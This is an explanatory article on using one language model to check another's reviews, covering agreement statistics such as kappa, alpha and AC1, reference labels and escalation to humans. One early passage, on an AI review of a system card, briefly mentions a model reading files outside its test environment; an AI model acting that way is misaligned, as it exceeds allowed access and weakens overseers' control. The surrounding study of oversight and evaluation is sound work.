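# Using one language model to grade another's review: agreement, self-preference and escalation to humans

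## The set-up: a first reviewer, a second reviewer and a human

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can evaluate text as well as write it. Given an essay, a chatbot's answer or a technical document, along with instructions on what to look for, a model returns a mark, a pass or fail, or a written critique. Researchers call a model in this role a *judge*. Its output on one case is its *verdict*. Judges are fast and cheap but make mistakes, so some users add a second model to check the first and have a human decide the cases that remain in doubt. The *first reviewer* is the model that assesses the original work, and the *second reviewer* is the model that checks this assessment. *Escalation* means sending a case to a human, or to a stronger model before a human. Users of this set-up need to decide how much weight to give the second model's agreement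 and which cases to send to the human.

Automatic measures that predate model judges, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare a text with a reference answer and often track human judgement poorly on complex or creative tasks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported that GPT-4, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists two other systems from 2023: G-Eval, which had GPT-4 assess generated text against explicit criteria, and AlpacaFarm, which simulated human preference data. Model judges spread quickly because of such results, although the 80% figure covers only people's preferences between chat answers. Later systems used one model to evaluate the scores, reasons or critiques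 of another. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) survey these systems in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*. They consider the approach promising but warn that models share biases, and that having one model judge another mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth.

The AI company Anthropic publishes a "system card", a long document on tests and risks, with its models. While preparing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, staff gave an older model, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the chapter on alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and access to many of the company's internal chat channels. They asked it to compare the draft with the internal discussion and look for material misrepresentations or missing concerns. They also asked it to avoid earlier reviews of this kind, so that those reviews would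 not bias its own.

Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate. Its reservations concerned selection:

- Staff had internally grouped one incident, in which a model read files outside its test environment, with two related observations that the card covered only in aggregate.
- The draft left out one borderline audit result.
- The draft's list of the audit's blind spots omitted some that staff had identified.

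The human authors answered each point. They said that they needed a third party's approval to describe the two observations, that the audit result was within noise, and that the main blind spot concerned behaviours too rare to characterise with any feasible number of tests. Anthropic's June 2026 card had a section of the same name, so the exercise has been done more than once.

This chain has a first reviewer and humans, but no second reviewer. An outside reader cannot easily tell whether Mythos 5 missed something in the chat channels, or whether its reservations were the most important ones.

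The AAAI-26 conference, a large AI meeting, came closer to the full arrangement. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review phase in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance) and drafted a review. It then checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. A critic checked the finished review for defects, and a person inspected the critic's adverse judgements for problems such as a revealed author identity or a missing section. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation, and the human committee decided whether to accept the paper.

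### Three tasks for the second reviewer

"Checking a review" can mean several different jobs, and a good result on one says little about the others.

The second reviewer can judge the same work as the first. In the Anthropic case, another model would receive the same draft and chat channels and write its own opinion, and staff would compare the two opinions. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to harmful requests in different languages, uses this design. One judge from Anthropic and one from Alibaba each labelled every response, and neither company had made any of the models under test. When two judges disagree on a question with a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

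A different job is to grade the review itself, which raises two questions. Soundness is whether the points in the review are true and supported by the work. Completeness, which many papers call coverage or recall, is whether the review raises the points that it ought to raise. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contains a prompt for each of two approaches. In one, a model reads a critique next to the material it criticises and gives its accuracy a score from 0 to 1. In the other, a model matches the critique against critiques written by humans and computes

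precision = matched points / points in the model's critique

recall = matched points / points in the human critiques

*EnGRICH* (2026) combines precision and recall into a single score, F1 = 2M / (a + h), where M is the total weight of the matches, a is the number of claims in the model's critique and h is the number of items on the human checklist. Suppose a review of a safety report makes eight objections, an expert's list has five, and four of them match. Precision is 4/8 = 0.50, recall is 4/5 = 0.80, and F1 is 8/13, or about 0.62. Each claim can match only one item, so one vague complaint cannot count as a match for several specific ones. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also matches critiques to expert checklists one to one because, as its title suggests, a judge can reach the right verdict for bad reasons.

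Precision in this sense is only a proxy for soundness, because finding a real fault that the expert missed lowers the first reviewer's precision. To establish soundness, the second reviewer must examine the work itself, which in the Anthropic case would require access to the chat channels. A second model given only the published review could assess little beyond clarity and coherence, which is the weakness that Silva and colleagues warn about.

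Completeness figures also need careful interpretation, because they depend on how points are matched between reviews and on how long the reviews are. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewing, found that model-written reviews recovered on average 89% of the strengths and 79% of the weaknesses in human reviews. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 recovered 52% of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers for papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and 33% for the journal *Nature Communications*. GPT-5 also raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers. When the researchers compared equal numbers of concerns, most of GPT-5's lead over individual humans disappeared.

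The same study has the clearest evidence that grading a review and judging the work are separate abilities. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 grade reviews of 50 ICLR submissions on a seven-point scale. Reviews by the model Qwen3 averaged 5.8, while human reviews averaged 3.5. Yet Qwen3's own scores for the papers barely differed between those the conference accepted, which averaged 7.95, and those it rejected, which averaged 7.86. Human reviewers' scores for the two groups differed by 1.53 points. That gap is partly due to the conference using those scores in its decisions, but Qwen3's scores also showed no significant correlation with the human ones.

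The remaining task is to choose between two reviews of the same work. Silva and colleagues describe a training method called Meta-Rewarding, in which a model answers questions, judges its own answers, and then compares pairs of those judgements. The preferred judgements are used to train the model in the next round. In other work they survey, a model picks the best judgement from a pool or writes a final one that draws on all of them. Such choices are useful for training and for selecting among candidates, but less useful for deciding whether a human should look at a particular safety report, because the preferred review may still be poor.

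Peer review uses a confusingly similar term, "meta-review", for something else. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a summary of several reviewers' opinions, written for the senior committee member who handles the paper. The summary need not check any of the reviews.

A second reviewer that grades or compares reviews has to see the first reviewer's output. If the second reviewer judges the work again instead, the designer can choose whether to show it that output. This choice can affect performance. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), nearly every combination of model and prompt did worse when the model reviewed its own first verdict.

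### The form of a verdict

The simplest verdict is a label, such as pass or fail. Labels are easy to compare because they either match or don't, but someone still has to decide how to handle output that fits no label. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* counts such output as a missing verdict.

A score carries more information, but judges use the same scale differently. On the ICLR papers, human reviewers gave 4.3 on average and GPT-5 gave 6.8. GPT-5's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with the human averages, so the two broadly agreed on which papers were better. Coarse scales can also cause ties. In the Meta-Rewarding work, a five-point scale produced them frequently, and scores clustered near the top.

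In a pairwise choice, the judge picks the better of two items or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues expected these choices to vary less than absolute scores when the judge model changes. However, comparing every pair among n items takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten items and 4,950 for a hundred. The judge can also compare items on one quality at a time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judges in several languages, has the judge choose separately on criteria such as relevance and naturalness, in one prompt or in several, with or without written reasons.

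A rubric breaks the question into yes/no criteria. For a safety report, these might include whether it identifies which version of the system the testers used and whether it describes the tests that failed. When two reviewers disagree, a rubric shows which criteria they disagree on. Some of the judges of judges that Silva and colleagues survey give only one true-or-false answer on whether the judgement meets all the criteria, which hides where the disagreement is.

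A cut-off, or a rule such as "fail if any criterion fails", turns a score into a label. This conversion loses information. The appropriate agreement coefficient also depends on the form of the verdict.

### Where reference labels come from

Measuring how often a reviewer is right requires an answer that the study treats as correct, usually called a *reference label*. It may come from experts, a majority of ordinary people, or a program that can check the answer.

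Experts are the natural choice for safety reports, but their answers are not always settled. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests models on a related task, assessing whether technical documentation complies with the EU's AI Act. The compliance experts its researchers interviewed consistently said that such assessments lack clear standards. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which deals with medical devices, proposes that qualified safety and domain experts write the reference analyses and that researchers record any disagreements. Open-ended reviews vary even more. Fichtl and colleagues found that a single human reviewer at ICLR raised, on average, only 27% of the weaknesses that the paper's other reviewers had raised. At *Nature Communications*, the figure was 14%. A model that misses most of a human reviewer's points may therefore do no worse than another human reviewer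 would.

A crowd of users can judge questions of taste. Chatbot Arena, the voting site behind part of the 2023 result, collected about 30,000 votes in a month from users who compared two anonymous chatbots at a time. For factual questions, researchers can sometimes create test cases with known answers. Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers and measured how many their system caught. These labels are hard to dispute, but they cover only the kinds of error the researchers thought to insert.

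Models can also supply reference labels, but this carries risks. The safety benchmark *BabelSafe* (2026) derives its labels from the agreement of five models, and human annotators agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time on average. If one of the five, or a close relative, later serves as a reviewer, the reference labels may contain the same mistakes it makes, which would then count as correct answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of circularity in research on search engines. It recommends comparing individual labels with human ones, because two sets of labels can produce the same ranking of systems and still disagree on many individual cases.

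A human check on model labels also depends on which cases the human sees. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one annotator labelled chatbot responses without seeing the automated labels. The annotator agreed with the automated judge on 93 of 100 responses drawn at random, but on only 15 of 25 others picked from two classes that proved hard to tell apart. Both samples are needed, because the random one estimates how often the judge is right overall and the other shows where it is less reliable.

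### The 1,000-report example

In this example, which uses invented counts, an organization receives 1,000 safety reports. Experts read all of them, fail 100 as bad and pass 900 as sound, and their decisions serve as the reference labels. Two model reviewers judge every report separately, and each flags the ones it would fail.

**The 1,000-report example (invented counts)**

| Experts' decision | Both reviewers flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags | Total |
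|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fail (bad report) | 42 | 18 | 18 | 22 | 100 |
| Pass (sound report) | 24 | 36 | 36 | 804 | 900 |
| All reports | 66 | 54 | 54 | 826 | 1,000 |

Each reviewer flags 120 of the 1,000 reports, of which 60 are bad and 60 are sound. It correctly flags those 60 bad reports and correctly passes 840 sound ones, so it is right about 900 reports, or 90%, though the two reviewers are not right about the same 900.

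## Measuring how far two reviewers agree

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. In the 1,000-report example, both reviewers flag 66 reports and neither flags 826, so they agree on 892 and their raw agreement is 0.89. Two reviewers who each flag few reports will have high raw agreement whatever they base their flags on, because both will leave most reports unflagged. Statisticians have therefore developed coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance. They define chance agreement in different ways, so two common coefficients give 0.49 and 0.86 on these counts.

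None of the coefficients uses the experts' decisions, so shared errors count as agreement. The 892 agreements include 46 on which both reviewers are wrong (22 bad reports that neither flags and 24 sound ones that both flag).

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the most widely used correction in 1960. With p_o for raw agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

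A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. To find p_e, Cohen assumed that each rater keeps their own rate of using each label but assigns the labels without regard to the case. Each reviewer in the example flags 12% of reports. Under that assumption, both would flag 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144 of the reports and both would pass 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.7888, or about 0.79, which gives

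kappa = (0.892 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.1032 / 0.2112 = 0.49

The same result can be expressed as a reduction in disagreements. If the two reviewers flagged reports at random at these rates, they would disagree on about 211 of 1,000 reports. They disagreed on 108, which is 49% fewer.

As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, chance agreement has to be calculated from a model of how raters would assign labels if they had no real agreement, and other models are possible. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, averages the two raters' label rates before computing chance agreement, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps them separate. The two coefficients are equal in the example because both reviewers flag 12%. If the first reviewer instead flagged 200 reports and the second flagged 40 of those 200, kappa would be 0.29 and pi 0.24. Pi is lower because it treats the difference in flagging rates as disagreement,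 while kappa partly allows for it.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha, named after Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same case. D_e is the average disagreement between any two verdicts in the whole collection, whichever cases they belong to. For plain labels, the disagreement is 0 if two verdicts match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference, and ranks have their own measure.

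The example contains 2,000 verdicts, of which 240 are flags and 1,760 are passes. The reviewers differ on 108 of 1,000 reports, so D_o = 0.108. Two verdicts drawn at random differ with probability

D_e = 2 × 240 × 1,760 / (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.2113

so alpha = 1 − 0.108 / 0.2113 = 0.49. With two reviewers, plain labels and many cases, alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi. Its advantage is flexibility: it can handle three or more judges, ordered scores, and cases where a judge returned no usable verdict.

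### Why rare flags lower kappa

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose the two reviewers still disagreed on 108 reports, but each flagged 500. Raw agreement would still be 0.89, but chance agreement would be 0.50 instead of 0.79, so kappa would be 0.78 instead of 0.49. The 108 disagreements lower kappa more when flags are rare because random flagging would have produced only 211 disagreements, compared with 500 when flags are common. This is called the *prevalence problem* or the kappa paradox.

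The effect is most severe when one rater gives every item the same label. Raw agreement then equals chance agreement, so kappa is exactly 0. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, wherever one annotator gave every item the dominant label. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, and kappa was again 0.00. If both raters give every item the same label, chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which had two models label research papers, treats kappa as undefined then and reports other measures.

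The prevalence problem also makes it hard to compare batches of work. Suppose the share of bad reports in the example fell from 10% to 1%, while the reviewers treated bad and sound reports as before. Raw agreement would rise from 0.89 to 0.92, and kappa would fall from 0.49 to 0.38. An organization tracking either number could wrongly conclude that its reviewers had changed.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different estimate of chance agreement in the 2000s. His coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa, but for K labels its chance term is

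p_e = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ π_k (1 − π_k)

where π_k is the average share of verdicts that carry label k. With two labels this reduces to 2π(1 − π). In the example it is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.2112, so

AC1 = (0.892 − 0.2112) / (1 − 0.2112) = 0.6808 / 0.7888 = 0.86

Gwet reasons that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that a guess between two labels matches the other rater's label half the time. He takes lopsided labels as a sign of little guessing, and estimates the share of guessed cases as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when one label dominates. In the example, this share is 0.42, so the chance term is half that, or 0.21.

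Supporters of AC1 object that kappa can be zero even when two raters agree on 13 of 14 items. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality-disorder diagnoses, repeats Gwet's argument that chance agreement should not exceed 0.5, whereas in kappa it can approach 1. For one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. This stability is one reason researchers with imbalanced labels choose AC1, as in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), where models decided which papers a literature review should include.

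The objection to AC1 is that it can be high when the reviewers' only similarity is that they rarely flag reports. If both reviewers in the example flagged 12% of reports at random, their raw agreement would be about 0.79 and their kappa about 0, but their AC1 would be 0.73. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites Vach and Gerke (2023), who argue that AC1 uses a different model of chance from kappa and so is not a corrected version of it. Each set of counts below has 108 disagreements in 1,000 reports.

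| Reports each reviewer flags | Reports both flag | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 446 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 120 | 66 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| 54 | 0 | 0.89 | −0.06 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the reviewers never flag the same report, yet AC1 is at its highest. That is a serious drawback for an organization that uses flags to find rare bad reports. AC1 is better suited to questions such as how many labels in a dataset would change if one reviewer replaced the other, although raw agreement measures that more directly.

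*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) shows kappa and AC1 moving in opposite directions on real data. Four models searched a sample of 15,600 annual filings for numerical limits in companies' debt agreements. Gun then changed one rule so that limits found in documents attached to a filing also counted. The share of filings each model flagged rose from roughly one in five by about three percentage points, while disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Because flags had become more common, kappa still rose for all six pairs and AC1 fell for all six.

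According to Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, experts disagree even on whether chance agreement should depend on the number of categories, the skew of the labels or the difficulty of the task. It is safest to publish all four counts so that readers can compute whichever coefficient they prefer. When flags are rare, it also helps to report the share of flagged cases that both reviewers flagged. Gun measures disagreement as one minus this share. In the example, at least one reviewer flags 174 reports and both flag 66 of them, or 38%. A safety team learns more about its reviewers from this share than from the coefficients of 0.49 and 0.86.

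### Ordered scores and differences in strictness

With scores from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. The most common weights are quadratic. For scores i and j on a scale with k points,

w = 1 − [(i − j) / (k − 1)]²

Weighted raw agreement is the average of w over the observed pairs of scores. Weighted chance agreement is the average of w over the pairs expected if the reviewers scored independently. Both go into the kappa formula as before. With two labels the weights have no effect, so the example still gives 0.49. Gwet's AC2 applies the same weights to AC1. *PrivDev* (2026) uses AC2 in its work on privacy labels for software.

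On a five-point scale, quadratic weights give partial credit of 0.94 to scores one point apart and 0.75 to scores two points apart. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters never disagreed by more than one level, and weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than the unweighted value. This much partial credit is reasonable if small differences have no consequences. But if a report needs a 4 to pass, the difference between a 3 and a 4 decides the outcome, so the organization should also compute agreement on the pass or fail decisions.

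Many studies report correlation instead, usually Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Correlation ignores any constant difference in strictness. Suppose the first reviewer gives 100 reports each of the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second reviewer always scores one point lower. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the reviewers never give the same score. With a pass mark of 4, the second reviewer fails all 100 reports to which the first gave a 4. Quadratically weighted kappa is 0.71 and alpha, using squared differences, is 0.67. The relation between weighted kappa and correlation is exact:

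weighted kappa = 2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two reviewers' scores, and d is the difference between their averages. Weighted kappa equals the correlation r only if the reviewers' scores have the same average and the same spread. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated how general the legal issues in court judgments were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.63 but a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.48, so by the formula they must have differed in average, spread or both.

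*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports several measures of agreement between three small judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In its benchmark, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and the judges score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. On 300 translations, the judges had an alpha of 0.82 and an average correlation of 0.83. They gave exactly the same score 59% of the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time. Unlike alpha, these two percentages show how many cases a rule would escalate to a human. A rule that escalated every difference between two of these judges would send about 41% of cases, while one that ignored one-point differences would send about 8%.

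The choice of translations affects these figures too. Burkert and colleagues drew the 300 translations evenly from four score bands, although most translations in normal use score near the top. On the full set, averaged across languages, the judges were within one point 95% of the time, but alpha was only 0.77. This is probably the prevalence problem again, because when most scores are high, random pairs of scores differ less and the same small disagreements lower alpha more.

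Burkert and colleagues also compared the judges with three professional linguists, using the linguists' agreement with one another as a yardstick. The judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the linguists' average but was 0.21 points lower. The researchers correctly argue that a constant offset does not affect the ranking of the translation models, but the offset varied by language. The judges were 0.35 points stricter than the linguists for languages with a moderate amount of online text, and no stricter for those with the least. This difference does not show in the correlations, which were 0.77 and 0.78 for the two groups. Anyone comparing translation quality between the groups would have to correct for it.

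### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of raw agreement with kappa. It tested 21 judges from nine developers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. MT-Bench contains 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, with human preferences as reference labels. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is known to be preferable. The paper measures how far each judge agrees with the reference labels, using the same arithmetic as for two reviewers.

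On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51, with a gap of 0.34 to 0.41 for every judge. The average gap was about 0.24 on JudgeBench and 0.10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates a judge's ability, and recommend kappa or alpha as the main figure.

The general advice is sound, but correction for chance cannot explain the whole MT-Bench gap. Rearranging the kappa formula gives

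gap = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

Norman and colleagues describe the labels on MT-Bench (first answer better, second answer better, tie) as balanced, with chance agreement of about one third. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 0.849. With chance agreement of one third, its kappa would be 0.77, less than 8 points below raw agreement, but the reported kappa is 0.511. Getting from 0.849 to 0.511 on the same items requires chance agreement of 0.69. Balanced labels cannot produce that, because if the humans used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would be exactly one third whatever the judge did. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they keep it low.

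The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Raw agreement leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A judge that rarely declares a tie would get most of those comparisons wrong, which would lower its kappa but not its published raw agreement. This could be enough to explain the gap. Suppose, hypothetically, that humans called 15% of comparisons a tie, the judge never did, and both otherwise favoured each position equally often. A judge with 0.849 agreement on the rest would agree on only 72% of all comparisons, and its kappa would be about 0.52. Of the 33-point gap, about 13 points would come from including the ties and 20 from correcting for chance.

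The RewardBench figures pass the same test. Norman and colleagues randomised which answer came first, so chance agreement should be about 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had raw agreement of 0.943, which implies a kappa of 0.886, close to the reported 0.879. Without randomisation, kappa would have been 0 for every judge, because the standard procedure always puts the better answer first and so gives every item the same reference label. Some JudgeBench figures, however, look as inconsistent as those on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Two judges that both match over 95% of the same labels would have similar chance agreement, so here too the raw figure and kappa may not cover the same items.

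A kappa of 0.4 to 0.5 on MT-Bench is still a fair description of how the judges did when ties counted. But the 34 to 41 points should not be subtracted from any judge's raw agreement as a general correction, and a study that reports both raw agreement and kappa should compute them on the same cases.

The judges' rankings also depended on the benchmark. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Kappas on MT-Bench were so close together that small differences moved a judge several places, whereas on JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The tables also show that kappa and alpha can differ for two raters, although Norman and colleagues say that they coincide for plain labels. For Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, kappa was 0.289 and alpha 0.257, as one would expect if the judge used the labels at different rates from the reference. The same judge had a strong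 position effect, a bias towards answers in a particular position.

### Six judges of chatbot safety

Low corrected agreement can have quite different causes. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge chatbot responses without reference answers. One set contained 300 responses to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as hiring. The other contained 56 responses to requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. For each response, the judges answered yes or no on six criteria, including whether it was safe, whether it refused the request and whether it explained its decision. These are some of the results for English:

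| Set | Criterion | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Advice | Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Advice | Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| Advice | Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Violence | Refusal | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Violence | Safety | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Violence | Cultural sensitivity | 53.8% | 0.03 |

In the advice set, the judges agreed far more often on refusal than on explanation, yet alpha was lower for refusal. The chatbot almost never refused these requests, so random labelling at the same rates would also have produced nearly perfect agreement. Six judges form 15 pairs, giving 4,500 pairs of verdicts over 300 responses, and with raw agreement of 99.8%, only about ten of those pairs disagreed. Two responses on which a single judge dissented could account for all of them. An alpha of 0.40 based on so few cases is weak evidence of how well the judges recognise refusals. In the violence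 set, where refusals were common, alpha was 0.90.

The judges had a real disagreement about safety in the advice set. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges did not apply that standard. Raw agreement was still 74% because the others all tended to answer "safe", but this was no better than chance. A clearer instruction on whether such advice is acceptable might resolve the disagreement, but adding more responses would not.

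Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw and corrected agreement together. This is better than using corrected agreement as the main figure, because neither number alone distinguishes the refusal result from the safety result. Reporting how often each judge used each label would distinguish them immediately.

### How precise a coefficient is

A coefficient computed on a sample of cases would have been somewhat different on another sample. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is the *bootstrap*. For the example, it works as follows:

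1. Draw 1,000 reports at random from the 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute kappa on the reports drawn.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The range that remains is a 95% interval.

Each draw must take a whole case with both reviewers' verdicts, because drawing the verdicts separately would destroy the agreement the coefficient measures. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* (2026), a study of answers to dental patients, uses 5,000 draws and keeps the three evaluators' scores for each answer together. Related verdicts should also stay together. If a rubric has ten yes/no criteria, the ten verdicts on one report are not independent, so the bootstrap should draw whole reports, not single verdicts.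 When the sample comes from separate groups, as in *Whose Safety?*, the bootstrap can draw within each group.

For the 1,000 reports, the interval is roughly 0.87 to 0.91 for raw agreement, 0.84 to 0.89 for AC1 and 0.41 to 0.57 for kappa. Kappa's interval is the widest because kappa depends heavily on the small number of flagged reports. With 100 reports in the same proportions, its interval would be about three times as wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.75, so a pilot of that size could not distinguish poor agreement from good.

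These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of cases. They leave out the variation between runs of the same model on the same input, a limit Gun notes for similar intervals. They also rely on future reports resembling the sample, so a change in the share of bad reports can move kappa outside its interval even if the reviewers behave as before.

### Verbal labels such as "substantial"

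Many papers describe coefficients in words, usually using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement is poor at or below zero, slight up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch thought these boundaries useful but acknowledged they were arbitrary.

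These labels are particularly misleading when applied to different coefficients. In the 1,000-report example, the reviewers' agreement is "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Two reviewers flagging at random would reach "substantial" agreement by AC1. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026) reports a real case in which two raters agreed on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions. Kappa was 0.63 ("substantial") and AC1 was 0.885 ("almost perfect"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns against using the scale for AC1, because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

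An agreement threshold is more useful if it is based on the errors the organization can tolerate. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, took 300 time measurements from expert evaluators and added known amounts of random and systematic error to create 4,900 simulated evaluators. They could then work out how much error went with a given level of agreement on that task. A safety team could do something similar with reports its experts have already judged, by simulating reviewers who miss known shares of the bad ones. The results would hold only for reports of that kind, but the team could use them to estimate how many bad reports its reviewers miss, which it cannot do from a label such as "moderate" agreement.

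### Which coefficient to use

The appropriate coefficient depends mainly on the form of the verdict, and each one needs some plainer figures beside it.

| Verdict format | Coefficient | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, both common | Cohen's kappa | Raw agreement and each reviewer's flagging rate |
| Pass or fail, one rare | Kappa and AC1 | All four counts, and the share of flagged cases that both flagged |
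| Ordered score | Quadratically weighted kappa or ordinal alpha | Exact and within-one agreement, and the difference in average score |
| Choice between two items | Kappa, with ties as a third label | Raw agreement on the same comparisons, ties included |
| Rubric of yes/no criteria | Kappa for each criterion | Raw agreement and label rates for each criterion |
| Three or more judges, or missing verdicts | Krippendorff's alpha | Raw agreement and label rates for each judge |

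## Comparing model agreement with human agreement

In the 1,000-report example, each model reviewer's kappa with the experts' decisions is 0.49. Whether that is good depends on how well another qualified person would have agreed with the same decisions. Either model would be about as good as another expert whose kappa was 0.50, but much worse than one whose kappa was 0.80. A human baseline is more informative than a fixed cut-off, but only if the person and the model judge the same cases against the same target.

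### A fair comparison

*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, nearly meets these conditions. AI agents read a proposed change to a large open-source project, such as Linux or Kubernetes, and list its flaws and possible fixes. Model judges then decide whether each list contains the points the project's own experts raised. To check the judges, two people independently labelled 28 of the agents' responses, making 852 yes/no decisions each. They had the same inputs as the judges and did not see the judges' verdicts.

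The two people agreed on 89.6% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.75. A single model judgment agreed with a single person on 89.9% on average, with a kappa of 0.74. The comparison is fair because both figures compare one verdict with another on the same cases. The people also agreed with each other often enough for their agreement to be a useful benchmark.

A model can agree with people as well as they agree with each other but still make different kinds of errors. The benchmark's final label is the majority of nine judgments, three from each of three models. On the 763 decisions where the two people agreed, this majority differed from them 32 times, and every time it withheld credit that they had given. The two people's disagreements with each other were less one-sided. Their totals imply that the second person gave credit where the first did not about 64 times, and the reverse happened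 about 25 times. In safety review, a model could similarly match the experts' kappa while making nearly all its mistakes by passing bad reports.

The nine-judgment majority agreed with the two people on 92.4% and 89.7% of decisions, slightly more than the two people agreed with each other. That does not make it better than a person, because combining nine verdicts removes some random variation, an advantage neither person's labels had.

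### Pooled labels

Many studies instead combine several human ratings of each item into a *pooled label*, using the median, mean or majority, and measure how well the model agrees with it. They then compare the result with the agreement between individual humans. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* why this comparison favours the model.

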